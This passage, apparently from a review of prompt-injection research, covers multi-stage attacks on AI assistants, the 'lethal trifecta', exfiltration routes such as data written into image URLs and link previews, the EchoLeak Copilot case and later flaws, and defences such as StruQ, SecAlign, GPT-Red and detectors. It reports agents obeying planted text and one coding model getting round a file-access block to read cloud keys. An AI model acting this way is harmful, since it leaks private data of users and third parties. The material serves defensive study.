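| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its safety training or other restrictions, as in a jailbreak | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instruction survives beyond a single response | 17 |
| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
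| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attack achieves its purpose, such as stealing data or running code | 36 |

Attacks can skip or combine stages. Most need no reconnaissance, because the attacker has already written the text for a particular product. Command and control is possible only if the instruction persists.

The paper's abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, the introduction gives at least 15, and the breakdown by number of stages adds up to 22. The introduction's figure matches the one for 2025 and early 2026 alone. No attack went beyond five stages.

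Brodt and colleagues describe the 36 cases as "prominent" studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, but give no search method or rule for including them, so the sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all attacks have several stages. Attacks with four or more stages made up none of the 3 cases in 2023, 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. Part of the rise could reflect which attacks became well known. Products also gained memory and more tools over those years, which gave researchers more stages to demonstrate.

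An attack classified as having four stages can also be less elaborate than that suggests. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one example. The email's arrival in the context counted as initial access, and Copilot's automatic mixing of the email with private data counted as privilege escalation. The email counted as persistent because it stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again. The fourth stage was data theft.

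Brodt and colleagues attribute all 22 multi-stage attacks in their table to academic or commercial security researchers. Most of the targets were real products, so the count is good evidence that such attacks were possible outside a laboratory. It is not a count of victims, and the number of stages in an attack does not measure the damage it did. The Freysa transfer, the clearest financial loss among the 36 cases, took only three stages and is not one of the 22.

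## How an attack exposes private data

The landlord's email can put the tenant's other mail in a stranger's hands only if her assistant can read that mail, take in the landlord's text and send something out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave this combination its name. His three conditions are:

- access to private data, which is often the reason for giving an assistant tools in the first place
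- exposure to untrusted content, through any mechanism that could bring an attacker's text or images to the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker

Willison writes that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent that meets all three conditions of the trifecta into handing over its user's data. "Easily" is too strong for the more resistant recent models, since attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition succeeded only 0.5% of the time. The trifecta is more useful for testing whether a system's design makes theft possible than for predicting how often an attack will succeed, which depends partly on the model's resistance.

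Tools that look harmless individually can meet all three conditions when combined. Many people use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, to connect tools from different companies to one assistant. A calendar tool might supply the private data, a web reader the untrusted content, and a messaging tool a way to send the data out. Willison points out that vendors can fix flaws in their own products but cannot protect a user who combines tools this way. A single tool can also meet all three conditions, as GitHub's connector did in the attack that copied private project information into a public project.

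### Removing one condition

Suppose the landlord's email contains a paragraph telling AI assistants to collect the tenant's bank correspondence and send it to an outside address.

An attack cannot expose private data that the assistant has no access to. If the assistant can open only the message she has selected and starts each request with an empty memory, its context contains only the landlord's email and her question. The model may still follow the instructions in the paragraph, but it has no tool for fetching the bank's messages.

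The attacker cannot get the paragraph into the context if the assistant never reads untrusted content, for example because it works only on documents the tenant wrote herself. It is very hard for an email assistant to avoid untrusted content, because most of an inbox is other people's text. Restricting the assistant to known contacts would not be enough, because the landlord is a known contact and a stranger could write from a friend's hacked account.

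If the assistant cannot send data to an outsider, the model may still find the bank correspondence and copy it into its answer, but only the tenant sees the answer. Removing this ability requires removing the tool that sends email, preventing the assistant from opening web addresses, and having the software display answers without loading images or anything else from outside. Willison, in his running list *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, says the ability to send data out is generally the easiest condition to remove. Vendors seem to agree, since he reports that they have usually fixed such flaws by closing the route the data took.

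Removing one condition stops this theft but leaves other kinds of harm possible. An assistant that can send email but has no private data could still agree to the landlord's extra £200 in the tenant's name. One that can't send data out could delete her messages, misreport what the landlord wrote or save a false note to its memory. In a November 2025 post reproduced by Glama (2025), Willison wrote that the trifecta covers only data theft and that agents with tools face "even nastier risks". In a forum discussion, *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he criticised Meta's Rule of Two, a design rule that extends his trifecta, arguing that untrusted input and the power to change things can together do harm even when an agent has no access to sensitive data.

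The three conditions can hold at different times. If one session saves private data to memory, and a later session with web access reads that memory, an injection in the later session can make the system send the data out. Separate sessions therefore protect data only if nothing sensitive passes between them.

The trifecta also fits indirect injection better than direct injection. In a direct attack, the attacker reads the assistant's reply, so the reply itself can deliver the private data. An attacker therefore doesn't need an email tool or web access to extract a system prompt, and the attacker at the online shop could collect 50,000 customer records through an ordinary chat window.

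### What an attacker can reach

An injection can expose anything in the model's context or anything the model can fetch with its tools. This always includes the current conversation and whatever the user has pasted or uploaded into it. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST cite an attack that sent out data a user had uploaded.

Beyond the conversation, the attacker depends on what the product stores and what the user has connected. Willison's list includes demonstrations against most kinds of data that people keep on a computer or in an online account:

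| Kind of data | Product and date of Willison's entry | What an attack could send out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past chats | Claude, July 2026 | The user's name, home city and employer |
| Mailbox | Fellou, an AI web browser, October 2025 | The title of the latest email |
| Stored files | Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Links for downloading the user's files without logging in |
| Company database | Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Email addresses of potential customers |
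| Access keys | Google Antigravity, a coding tool, November 2025 | The keys to an Amazon cloud account |

Anthropic and Salesforce closed the routes these attacks used. When Willison wrote about Antigravity, Google listed data theft through the product's browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix.

Stolen access keys and passwords can do more damage than most other data, because whoever holds one can get into another system without further help from the AI. Willison advises people to give coding agents only keys for accounts outside live services, with strict spending limits. An attacker who can read a mailbox can also get into other accounts, because many services send password-reset links by email.

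A rule against reading a file may apply to only some of the tools that can reach it. By default, Antigravity refused to open files that the project's settings excluded, including the one with the cloud keys. After two attempts failed, the model used a general-purpose command that could display the file's contents. Access can also be wider than a user expects because of existing logins. Fellou could open the user's Gmail without anyone connecting the mailbox to the AI, because it worked in a browser where the user had already signed in.

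An attack can leak the data of people who have never used the assistant. A mailbox contains other people's messages, and Salesforce's potential customers had given their details to a company rather than an AI agent. They had no say in which tools the agent had.

Vassilev and colleagues call all of these thefts compromising connected resources. They use a separate category, leaking information from user interactions, for attacks in which planted text directs the model to persuade the user to reveal something new and then pass it to the attacker. Their example is the test in which a page planted by Greshake and colleagues led Bing Chat to get a user's real name. They describe such attacks as a blend of integrity and privacy attacks, since the attacker first has to corrupt what the model tells the user.

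Restricting an assistant's permissions, for example by disconnecting a mailbox, keeps an injection away from the mail but does not protect a password that the user is willing to type. A chatbot with no access to anyone's accounts can therefore gain access to private data, Willison's first condition, in the middle of a conversation. The user can refuse to answer, but has no such chance when an assistant searches their inbox without telling them. However, people may be less wary of a question from their own assistant than of the same question in a stranger's email.

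Attackers can also extract data through the user. Vassilev and colleagues mention attacks in which the model suggests that the user visit a web address containing the stolen information. The model could similarly ask the tenant, in plain text, to phone a number and read out her account details. No software setting fully prevents this, although she would have to do much more than open an email.

### How the data gets out

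Most documented routes rely on software requesting a web address. An address identifies a site, but it can also contain other text, such as words typed into a search box. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that following a link sends the requested address to the site, and that websites commonly log these addresses. If planted text gets a model to write private data into an address on the attacker's site, the attacker can read the data in the site's log once any software requests that address. The site's response doesn't matter, and the page doesn't need to exist.

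A feature that looks read-only can still send data. A tool that opens web pages, for example, has to send a request before it can read a page, and the model may have chosen what the request contains. Developers tend to call a tool read-only when it cannot change anything, and this one appears to fit because it leaves the user's files as they were and posts nothing. But users can't tell from that label who might learn something from the tool's requests.

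Images are a common route because software loads them automatically. Many chat applications let a model include an image in its answer by giving the image's address. When the application displays the answer, it requests the image from that address, and the request carries any data the model put in the address. The user may see a broken image or nothing. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it.

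Even that protection can fail if the user talks to the assistant through a messaging app. The security company PromptArmor notes in its *Threat Intelligence* pages that apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of any link in a message. Fetching the preview sends the same kind of request as clicking the link, so the data can leak as soon as the assistant replies.

A more obvious way to leak data is through an assistant that can send email or post in a shared space. Attackers can also use online forms. Some form services accept answers written into a web address, so a request for that address submits the form, and the attacker can then read the answers. Even a message to the assistant's own user can leak data. Copilot Cowork could email its user without asking for approval, and these emails could contain external images. Opening the email sent a request to whoever controlled the image's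 address.

Companies often let an AI system send requests only to approved sites, but this fails if an attacker can receive data through one of those sites. The agent Claude Cowork, for instance, could contact only certain sites, including Anthropic's own service for developers. In an attack that Willison describes, PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files to that service under the attacker's account. The Salesforce product's approved list still included an expired domain, so researchers registered the domain and received the customer data.

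Some products restrict addresses more tightly. Anthropic's tool for opening web pages in Claude refused to open addresses that the model had composed, which blocked the usual method of leaking data by writing it into an address. But the tool could still follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul found that a site could offer the model a series of links and learn data from the ones it chose. Each choice among 26 links could convey one letter of a name, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

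OpenAI checks the content of a request as well as its destination. Its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a system that tries to detect when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party. The system then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

A company may not notice a data theft if the request that sends the data out comes from a computer the company doesn't monitor. In ShadowLeak, a planted email led ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to take data from a connected Gmail account and send it to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from the service's computers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in the logs of an employer that monitored staff laptops. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June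 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no public evidence of victims.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how these pieces combine in a widely used product. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's workplace software, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, researchers at Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it on 11 June.

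The fullest account comes from Aim's own team, in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. A later case study, *EchoLeak*, by Pavan Reddy and Aditya Gujral of George Washington University, draws on public material and did not reproduce the attack. The data moved in five steps:

1. An outsider emailed an employee. The email contained instructions worded as if for the employee, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it through.
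2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search found the outsider's email along with internal material, and the software added both to the context.
3. The model followed the instructions in the email. It picked out sensitive information from the context and wrote it into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's application displayed the answer and automatically requested the image.
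5. The request went to a Microsoft service that the application trusted. That service passed it on to the attacker's server, which recorded the address and the data in it.

Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It had the same access as the employee, so one person's Copilot could not open a colleague's private files. The attack could expose only some of the data that Copilot could search. Ravia says it could expose anything in the context, meaning the conversation so far, the material Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. An employee's question about a merger might have exposed merger documents, while a question about holiday rules would probably have exposed much less.

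Microsoft had tried to block several of these steps. Besides the injection filter, Copilot had software that removed outside links from its answers, and the application would load images only from approved sites. All three protections had gaps. The link remover did not recognise every way of writing a link, and one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch outside addresses on request. Closing either of these two gaps would have stopped the automatic theft, even though the model would still have followed the attacker's instructions.

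Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The application requested the image when it displayed the answer. The employee did still have to ask Copilot a question for which the search returned the attacker's email. The researchers made that more likely by having the email cover many common workplace subjects. Ravia and the case study both describe the attack as starting with a question from the user, although Goldman's article gives the impression that Copilot read new mail in the background and acted on it.

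The employee would have had little reason to suspect anything. The planted instructions told Copilot not to mention the email, and, according to the case study, the result looked like a broken link or image.

The flaw appears to have been serious but has no known victims. Microsoft stated in its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that no one had exploited it. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aim had reported the problem in time for Microsoft to fix it before it affected customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in an assessment dated 14 June 2025, listed in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft runs the service and was in the best position to check, but it did not explain in the advisory how it did so. CISA may have recorded no exploitation only because there were no public reports of it.

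*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both assessed it as an attack that required no account with the victim's organisation and no action by the user.

The repair took about five months, and Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was on the very high side. Microsoft first tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. The case study dates the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory does not describe the change, but the case study reports that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming outside content. It also mentions reports of an option to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work.

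None of this fixed the underlying weakness, the mixing of instructions and data in one context. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting solution would require redesigning agents, but Aim sells protection for AI systems and so had a commercial interest in presenting the problem as general.

EchoLeak's reputation as the first attack of its kind needs some qualification. The case study calls it the first known case of an attacker "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from a live product, which is misleading because only researchers are known to have used it. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or severely limited what could leak, and that EchoLeak was the first in a major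 product without either limitation.

### Later disclosures

Researchers have continued to find similar flaws in other products. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* described a flaw in the Superhuman email service that exposed financial, legal and medical messages, including parts of more than 40 emails in a single response. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features within three days of the first report and finished its repairs the day before publication.

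A flaw in Amazon's coding tool Kiro could expose sensitive data from a programmer's computer. The security company Mindgard says in *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection* that it reported the flaw on 11 December 2025. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reported in August, when the details became public, that Amazon had fixed it in an update on 15 January. Kiro runs on the programmer's computer, so anyone who has not installed the update still has the flaw.

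A flaw in OpenAI's agent Codex, which OpenAI has fixed, exposed legal correspondence, financial plans and security notices from a connected mailbox. PromptArmor's *Codex for everything exfiltrates connected data* (2026) dates the first report of the flaw to 21 April. In August, other researchers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to send out a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

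The flaw in xAI's chatbot Grok went unfixed much longer. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) reports that asking Grok to summarise a malicious web page could expose the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts. Adversa AI told xAI about the flaw on 3 June and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, eleven weeks later. xAI had acknowledged the report but given no date for a fix.

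News of the Grok flaw somewhat overstated the exposure shown in the demonstration. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists chat histories among the leaked data, but the technical description mentions only the user's prompts in the attacked conversation. Those prompts can still be very revealing, and Adversa AI's demonstration used a conversation about the user's health.

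## Training and filtering against injection, and how well they hold

Vendors mostly fixed EchoLeak and similar flaws by blocking the route the data took out of the product, which left the model about as likely as before to obey planted text. To make that less likely, developers mark untrusted data in the prompt, train models to ignore instructions in it, and screen text with detectors before the model reads it. How well these defences appear to work depends heavily on how hard the tester attacks them.

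### Marking untrusted data

The simplest defence is to label the landlord's email as data. The tenant's assistant might put the email between delimiters and add a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to follow any instructions between them. Researchers call this spotlighting. Other versions add a reminder or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes all of these as prompt-level defences because they only restructure the prompt.

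Marking adds only a few tokens to each request and works with models that developers cannot retrain. But the label is just more text in the context, and nothing forces the model to act on it. In 2022, Riley Goodside tried an early defence of this kind by warning GPT-3 that the text might contain tricks, and it failed at once. Spotlighting was among the less effective of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested.

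Attackers can also imitate ordinary delimiters, so that the data seems to end early and a new request to begin. In tests by Chen and colleagues on Llama 7B, an open model, with no defence in place, a planted command alone succeeded in 6% of cases. When the planted text copied the application's headings and faked a finished answer before the command, it succeeded in 96%.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

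StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, marks the boundary between instructions and data with reserved tokens. To keep outsiders from forging these delimiters, its software deletes any copies from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy can join the pieces of another.

The developer then fine-tunes a base model on examples in this format. About half are ordinary examples with an instruction, sometimes data, and a good answer. In most of the rest, the data also contains an instruction borrowed from another example, and the correct answer ignores it. The borrowed instructions are harmless, so nobody has to write attacks for the training set. The model should learn to follow only instructions in the instruction part.

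The table shows attack success rates on 208 test cases. The attacks in the top two rows used the same text in every case, while software tailored the text in the bottom two rows to each case.

| Attack | Llama, no defence | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare command | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Copy of the application's delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
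| Text revised by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised using the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The attack in the last row requires access to the model's weights, which an outsider attacking a closed service does not have. The attack in the third row is more worrying because it needs only the model's responses. Chen and colleagues found that 68% of the texts this attack produced against the StruQ models, whether or not they succeeded, were close in meaning to the user's original request. StruQ's training examples had paired each request with an unrelated instruction, so the model had little practice with instructions that seemed to belong to the task.

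StruQ training had little effect on the models' usefulness. When GPT-4 compared their answers with those of a reference model, Llama's win rate rose from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%. The test uses only single requests, so it does not measure whether the training harms an agent that has to work through a to-do list.

SecAlign, a later method from an overlapping group of researchers, trains a model on examples that contain a planted instruction. Each example has two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the one that does what the user asked and less likely to give the one that follows the planted instruction. Meta-SecAlign-70B, the version that Meta trained, has a similar weakness to StruQ. In tests by Gong and colleagues, it resisted most of the obvious instructions but followed many that asked for a plausible error. They also tried instructions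 to produce harmful output that resembled a legitimate answer, such as an otherwise correct announcement that disclosed the organiser's private phone number. The model followed these in 18.4% of cases, with three attempts allowed and without the instructions being adapted to the model.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, introduced in 2024, extends the idea from two levels to several. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software labels each part of the context as coming from the system, the developer, the user or a tool, and that training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. For example, if a developer's prompt tells a bank's chatbot to discuss only banking and a customer asks for a poem, the chatbot should follow the developer. It should also ignore a web page that tells it to email the customer's balance to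 a stranger, because the page has no authority to give instructions.

Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI used this training in GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues later attacked an agent built on that model, with no other defence. After six rounds of revising the planted text, their attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases. The training may have helped, but the model was still far from secure.

### Training against an artificial attacker

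Wallace and colleagues argue that collections of human-written attacks are too small for this kind of training. A model can learn to resist the attack patterns in a collection but remain vulnerable to new ones. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem, in which models learned shortcuts instead of roles. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red, an internal-only model that attacks other models.

In each training exercise, a defending model works on an ordinary task, and GPT-Red can change one piece of outside text that the defender will read, such as a search result or the body of an email. GPT-Red is given a goal, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version, and automatic checks reject any attack that alters something a real outsider could not reach. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender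 gets one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. The defender has to complete the task because it could otherwise do well by ignoring everything its tools returned.

Attacks and defenses both improve as training continues. OpenAI put about as much computing power into GPT-Red as into the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models, then trained GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red's attacks. One type of attack imitates the model's own reasoning, exploiting a weakness that Ye and colleagues found independently. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

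OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The paper's tests of indirect injection were harder. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some datasets and all agentic coding tasks. The model's average resistance on these held-out tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Mistakes in the test labels and scoring explain some of the shortfall, but GPT-5.6 is much less secure against strong, unfamiliar attacks than one would expect from the 0.05% failure rate.

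OpenAI says the training did not affect the model's normal capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for either claim. Google DeepMind has also trained models against automated attacks. SecurityWeek reports that the success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5, and that Google did not claim the training would stop every such attack.

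### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate program, often a small classifier, that reads an email, web page or tool result before the main model does. If the text looks like an injection, the software withholds it or raises a warning. Other detectors use a language model to cut out the suspicious part and pass on the rest. A developer can add a detector to any model and update the detector without retraining the model.

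The main drawback is false alarms, in which the detector withholds harmless text. Even a low rate adds up when an agent reads many documents. Zhou and colleagues set a 0.5% limit on false alarms for their search screen. At that rate, if errors are independent, an agent that reads 40 clean pages during a task has an 18% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). If one page in 10,000 contains an attack, the detector withholds about 50 clean pages for every malicious page it could catch.

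A page that a detector removes may be unimportant, or it may be the bill the user asked the agent to pay. Ma and colleagues measured the effect on whole tasks by running agents with no attack present. Two detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed material the agent needed. Few people would keep using an assistant that failed that often, so a developer would probably have to make the detector less strict, which would let more attacks through.

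A detector can also add less protection than its accuracy suggests. Gupta and Tembey trained a probe to detect injections from a model's activations, and it worked best on attacks that the model resisted anyway. The protection a detector adds depends on how many of the attacks the model does not resist it stops, and an overall detection rate does not show this.

### Counting attempts

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal, but testers count cases in different ways. In the Gray Swan competition, each attempt was a case, which gave an overall rate of 3.2%. Other testers give the attacker several attempts at each scenario and count the scenario as broken if any of them works. Google DeepMind's Kurakin and colleagues report the reverse, the attack resistance rate after *k* attempts:

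ARR@*k* = (scenarios in which none of the first *k* attempts succeeded) ÷ (all scenarios)

The corresponding attack success rate is 1 − ARR@*k*. It can only stay the same or rise as *k* increases, so a rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The shortfall suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others, so extra attempts at the hard ones often failed. A single-attempt rate therefore poorly predicts what a persistent attacker can do.

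An attacker does not have to make every attempt on the victim. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red tested many messages on the simulation, then used what it had learned to attack the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. An attacker with access to the model behind the victim's assistant can practise in a similar way, although their copy may lack the product's other defences.

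### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks that Dong and colleagues used for their probes, became the most popular test of prompt injection after its release in 2024. It inserts prewritten attacks into the results of tool calls. According to Kurakin and colleagues, these attacks no longer worked on the most capable models by mid-2025.

That was real progress, but the attack texts were public, so a model or detector could do well by recognising their wording. A model that already resists attacks can also make a weak defence look good. When Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, it succeeded in 0.3% of cases, so any detector placed in front of that model would have appeared almost perfect.

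In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Attack success rates rose from near zero to over 90% for most of the twelve. Ma and colleagues point out that research on image recognition had followed the same course. Many defences in that field had looked strong against fixed attacks, and a 2020 study broke thirteen whose designers had already tested them against their own adaptive attacks.

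Ma and colleagues call the October results a valuable worst-case test, because the attackers had far more computing power and knowledge of the defences than most criminals would. People also helped write many of the attacks, which makes the tests hard to repeat. But attackers do not always need such advantages. That autumn, another group trained an attacking model that needed only feedback on whether each attempt had worked. It succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, two of the leading models at the time.

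The Gray Swan competition tested how well human attackers could adapt, and participants found successful attacks on all 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026, but the attacks seem less effective against newer models. When OpenAI replayed a set of them against GPT-5.6, none succeeded, although the scoring software wrongly counted one as a success.

New attacks on the same scenarios did better. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human participants. Against GPT-5.6, its success rate, averaged over attempts, was below 4%. Wallace and colleagues caution that these results do not make GPT-Red better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce. Replaying old attacks can show that a model has improved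 without showing how it would fare against new ones.

AutoDojo was designed to run adaptive tests with few enough resources that they could be routine. Its attacker has six rounds to improve its text, using only the success rate of each version. It is not told which defence is running or what the user will ask. On GPT-4o-mini, switching from AgentDojo's standard attacks to adaptive ones raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against the detector DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI.

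GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so these figures overstate the risk for newer ones. With PIGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attacks succeeded only 4.6% of the time. Still, PIGuard's perfect score against the standard attack overstated its protection on both models.

Ma and colleagues also found that the wording of the user's request affected how often attacks succeeded. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified both the action and its details, such as changing an address to one the user supplied. The rate rose to 54.2% when the user left the action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. A task planted in such a list can look like any other item, so a detector may find nothing unusual. Several defences that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model kept the rate at or below 11% for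 every type of request.

### Google DeepMind's test of November 2026

Kurakin and colleagues asked whether prompt injection was still possible now that the best models resist most human attackers. In each of their 100 scenarios, the attacker could add text to the last tool result in a user's task. An attempt counted as successful only if the model's next step was to call a particular tool, unrelated to the task, with almost exactly the inputs the attacker wanted. These tool calls were harmless.

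The attacker was an AI system that could revise its text and try up to 320 times per scenario. The researchers switched off Gemini's usual safety classifiers and other external defences, so its results are for the model alone. They accessed the open models through hosted services. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted the strongest attacker, which was built on Gemini 4 Argon.

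| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resists prompt injection far better than the open models. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on standard capability tests, so general ability does not guarantee resistance.

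The results also depend on which model writes the attacks. When the researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 150 attempts in each of the 100 scenarios. When they used Gemini 4 Argon to write the attacks, 13 of the scenarios had a successful attack within 150 attempts. A developer's figures can therefore become outdated even if its model doesn't change, because attackers get access to better models.

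Hiding the model's reasoning from the attacker helped somewhat. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and defender, resistance after 150 attempts was 73% with the reasoning hidden and 61% with it visible.

These figures do not measure the chance that an attacker could steal a Gemini user's data. In a separate test, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google's customers receive it, with the external defences on, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios where the attacker's goals were malicious. An attacker built on GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 attempts. In the main test, Gemini 3.6 Flash had withstood 150 attempts in only 3% of scenarios. The two tests used different attackers, numbers of attempts, defences and goals, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences made the model look safer.

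### What the extra attempts added

Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell by 21 percentage points between the 150th attempt and the end of the budget. A simple calculation shows whether that is more than extra attempts alone would produce. Suppose every attempt in every scenario has the same independent chance *p* of success. The share of scenarios that resist *k* attempts is then (1 − *p*)ᵏ. From the result after 150 attempts,

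(1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰ = 0.87

so *p* is about 0.09%. After 320 attempts, the expected share is

(1 − *p*)³²⁰ = 0.87^(320/150) ≈ 0.74

Thirteen scenarios broke in the first 150 attempts. On these assumptions, about 13 more would have broken by the end, bringing the total to about 26% of scenarios. In fact 21 more did, bringing it to 34%.

One explanation is that the attacker learned from its failures, so later attempts were more likely to succeed than earlier ones. This would be notable because the easiest scenarios tend to break first. Later attempts then face harder scenarios and would otherwise succeed less often, as seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.5.

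With only 100 scenarios, though, the gap could easily be due to chance. If 13 of 100 scenarios break, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 8% to 21%. Under the same calculation, those two rates give predictions of about 16% and 40% after 320 attempts, and the observed 34% is between them. The other Gemini models don't show a clear acceleration either. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the calculation predicts that 10% of scenarios would survive the full budget, and 10% did. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it predicts 8%, and 6% survived.

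### Why developers' figures are hard to compare

Developers now publish injection results in the safety reports and system cards for new models. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, as cited by Kurakin and colleagues, gives success rates below 1% against recent Gemini models and some Claude models for attacks reused from the Gray Swan competition. Yet Google DeepMind's own adaptive attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios. The results are compatible because the competition attacks were developed against other models, while the adaptive attacks were developed against Gemini 4 Argon itself.

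Results for other developers' models vary just as much with the test:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over attempts | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios, averaged over attempts | Below 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
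| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from its February 2026 system card, which VentureBeat describes. Attacks never worked when the model was writing code in a restricted environment, but most eventually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the last figure in the table from 78.6% to 57.1%. The coding result is almost no help to a company choosing a model for an agent that operates a computer.

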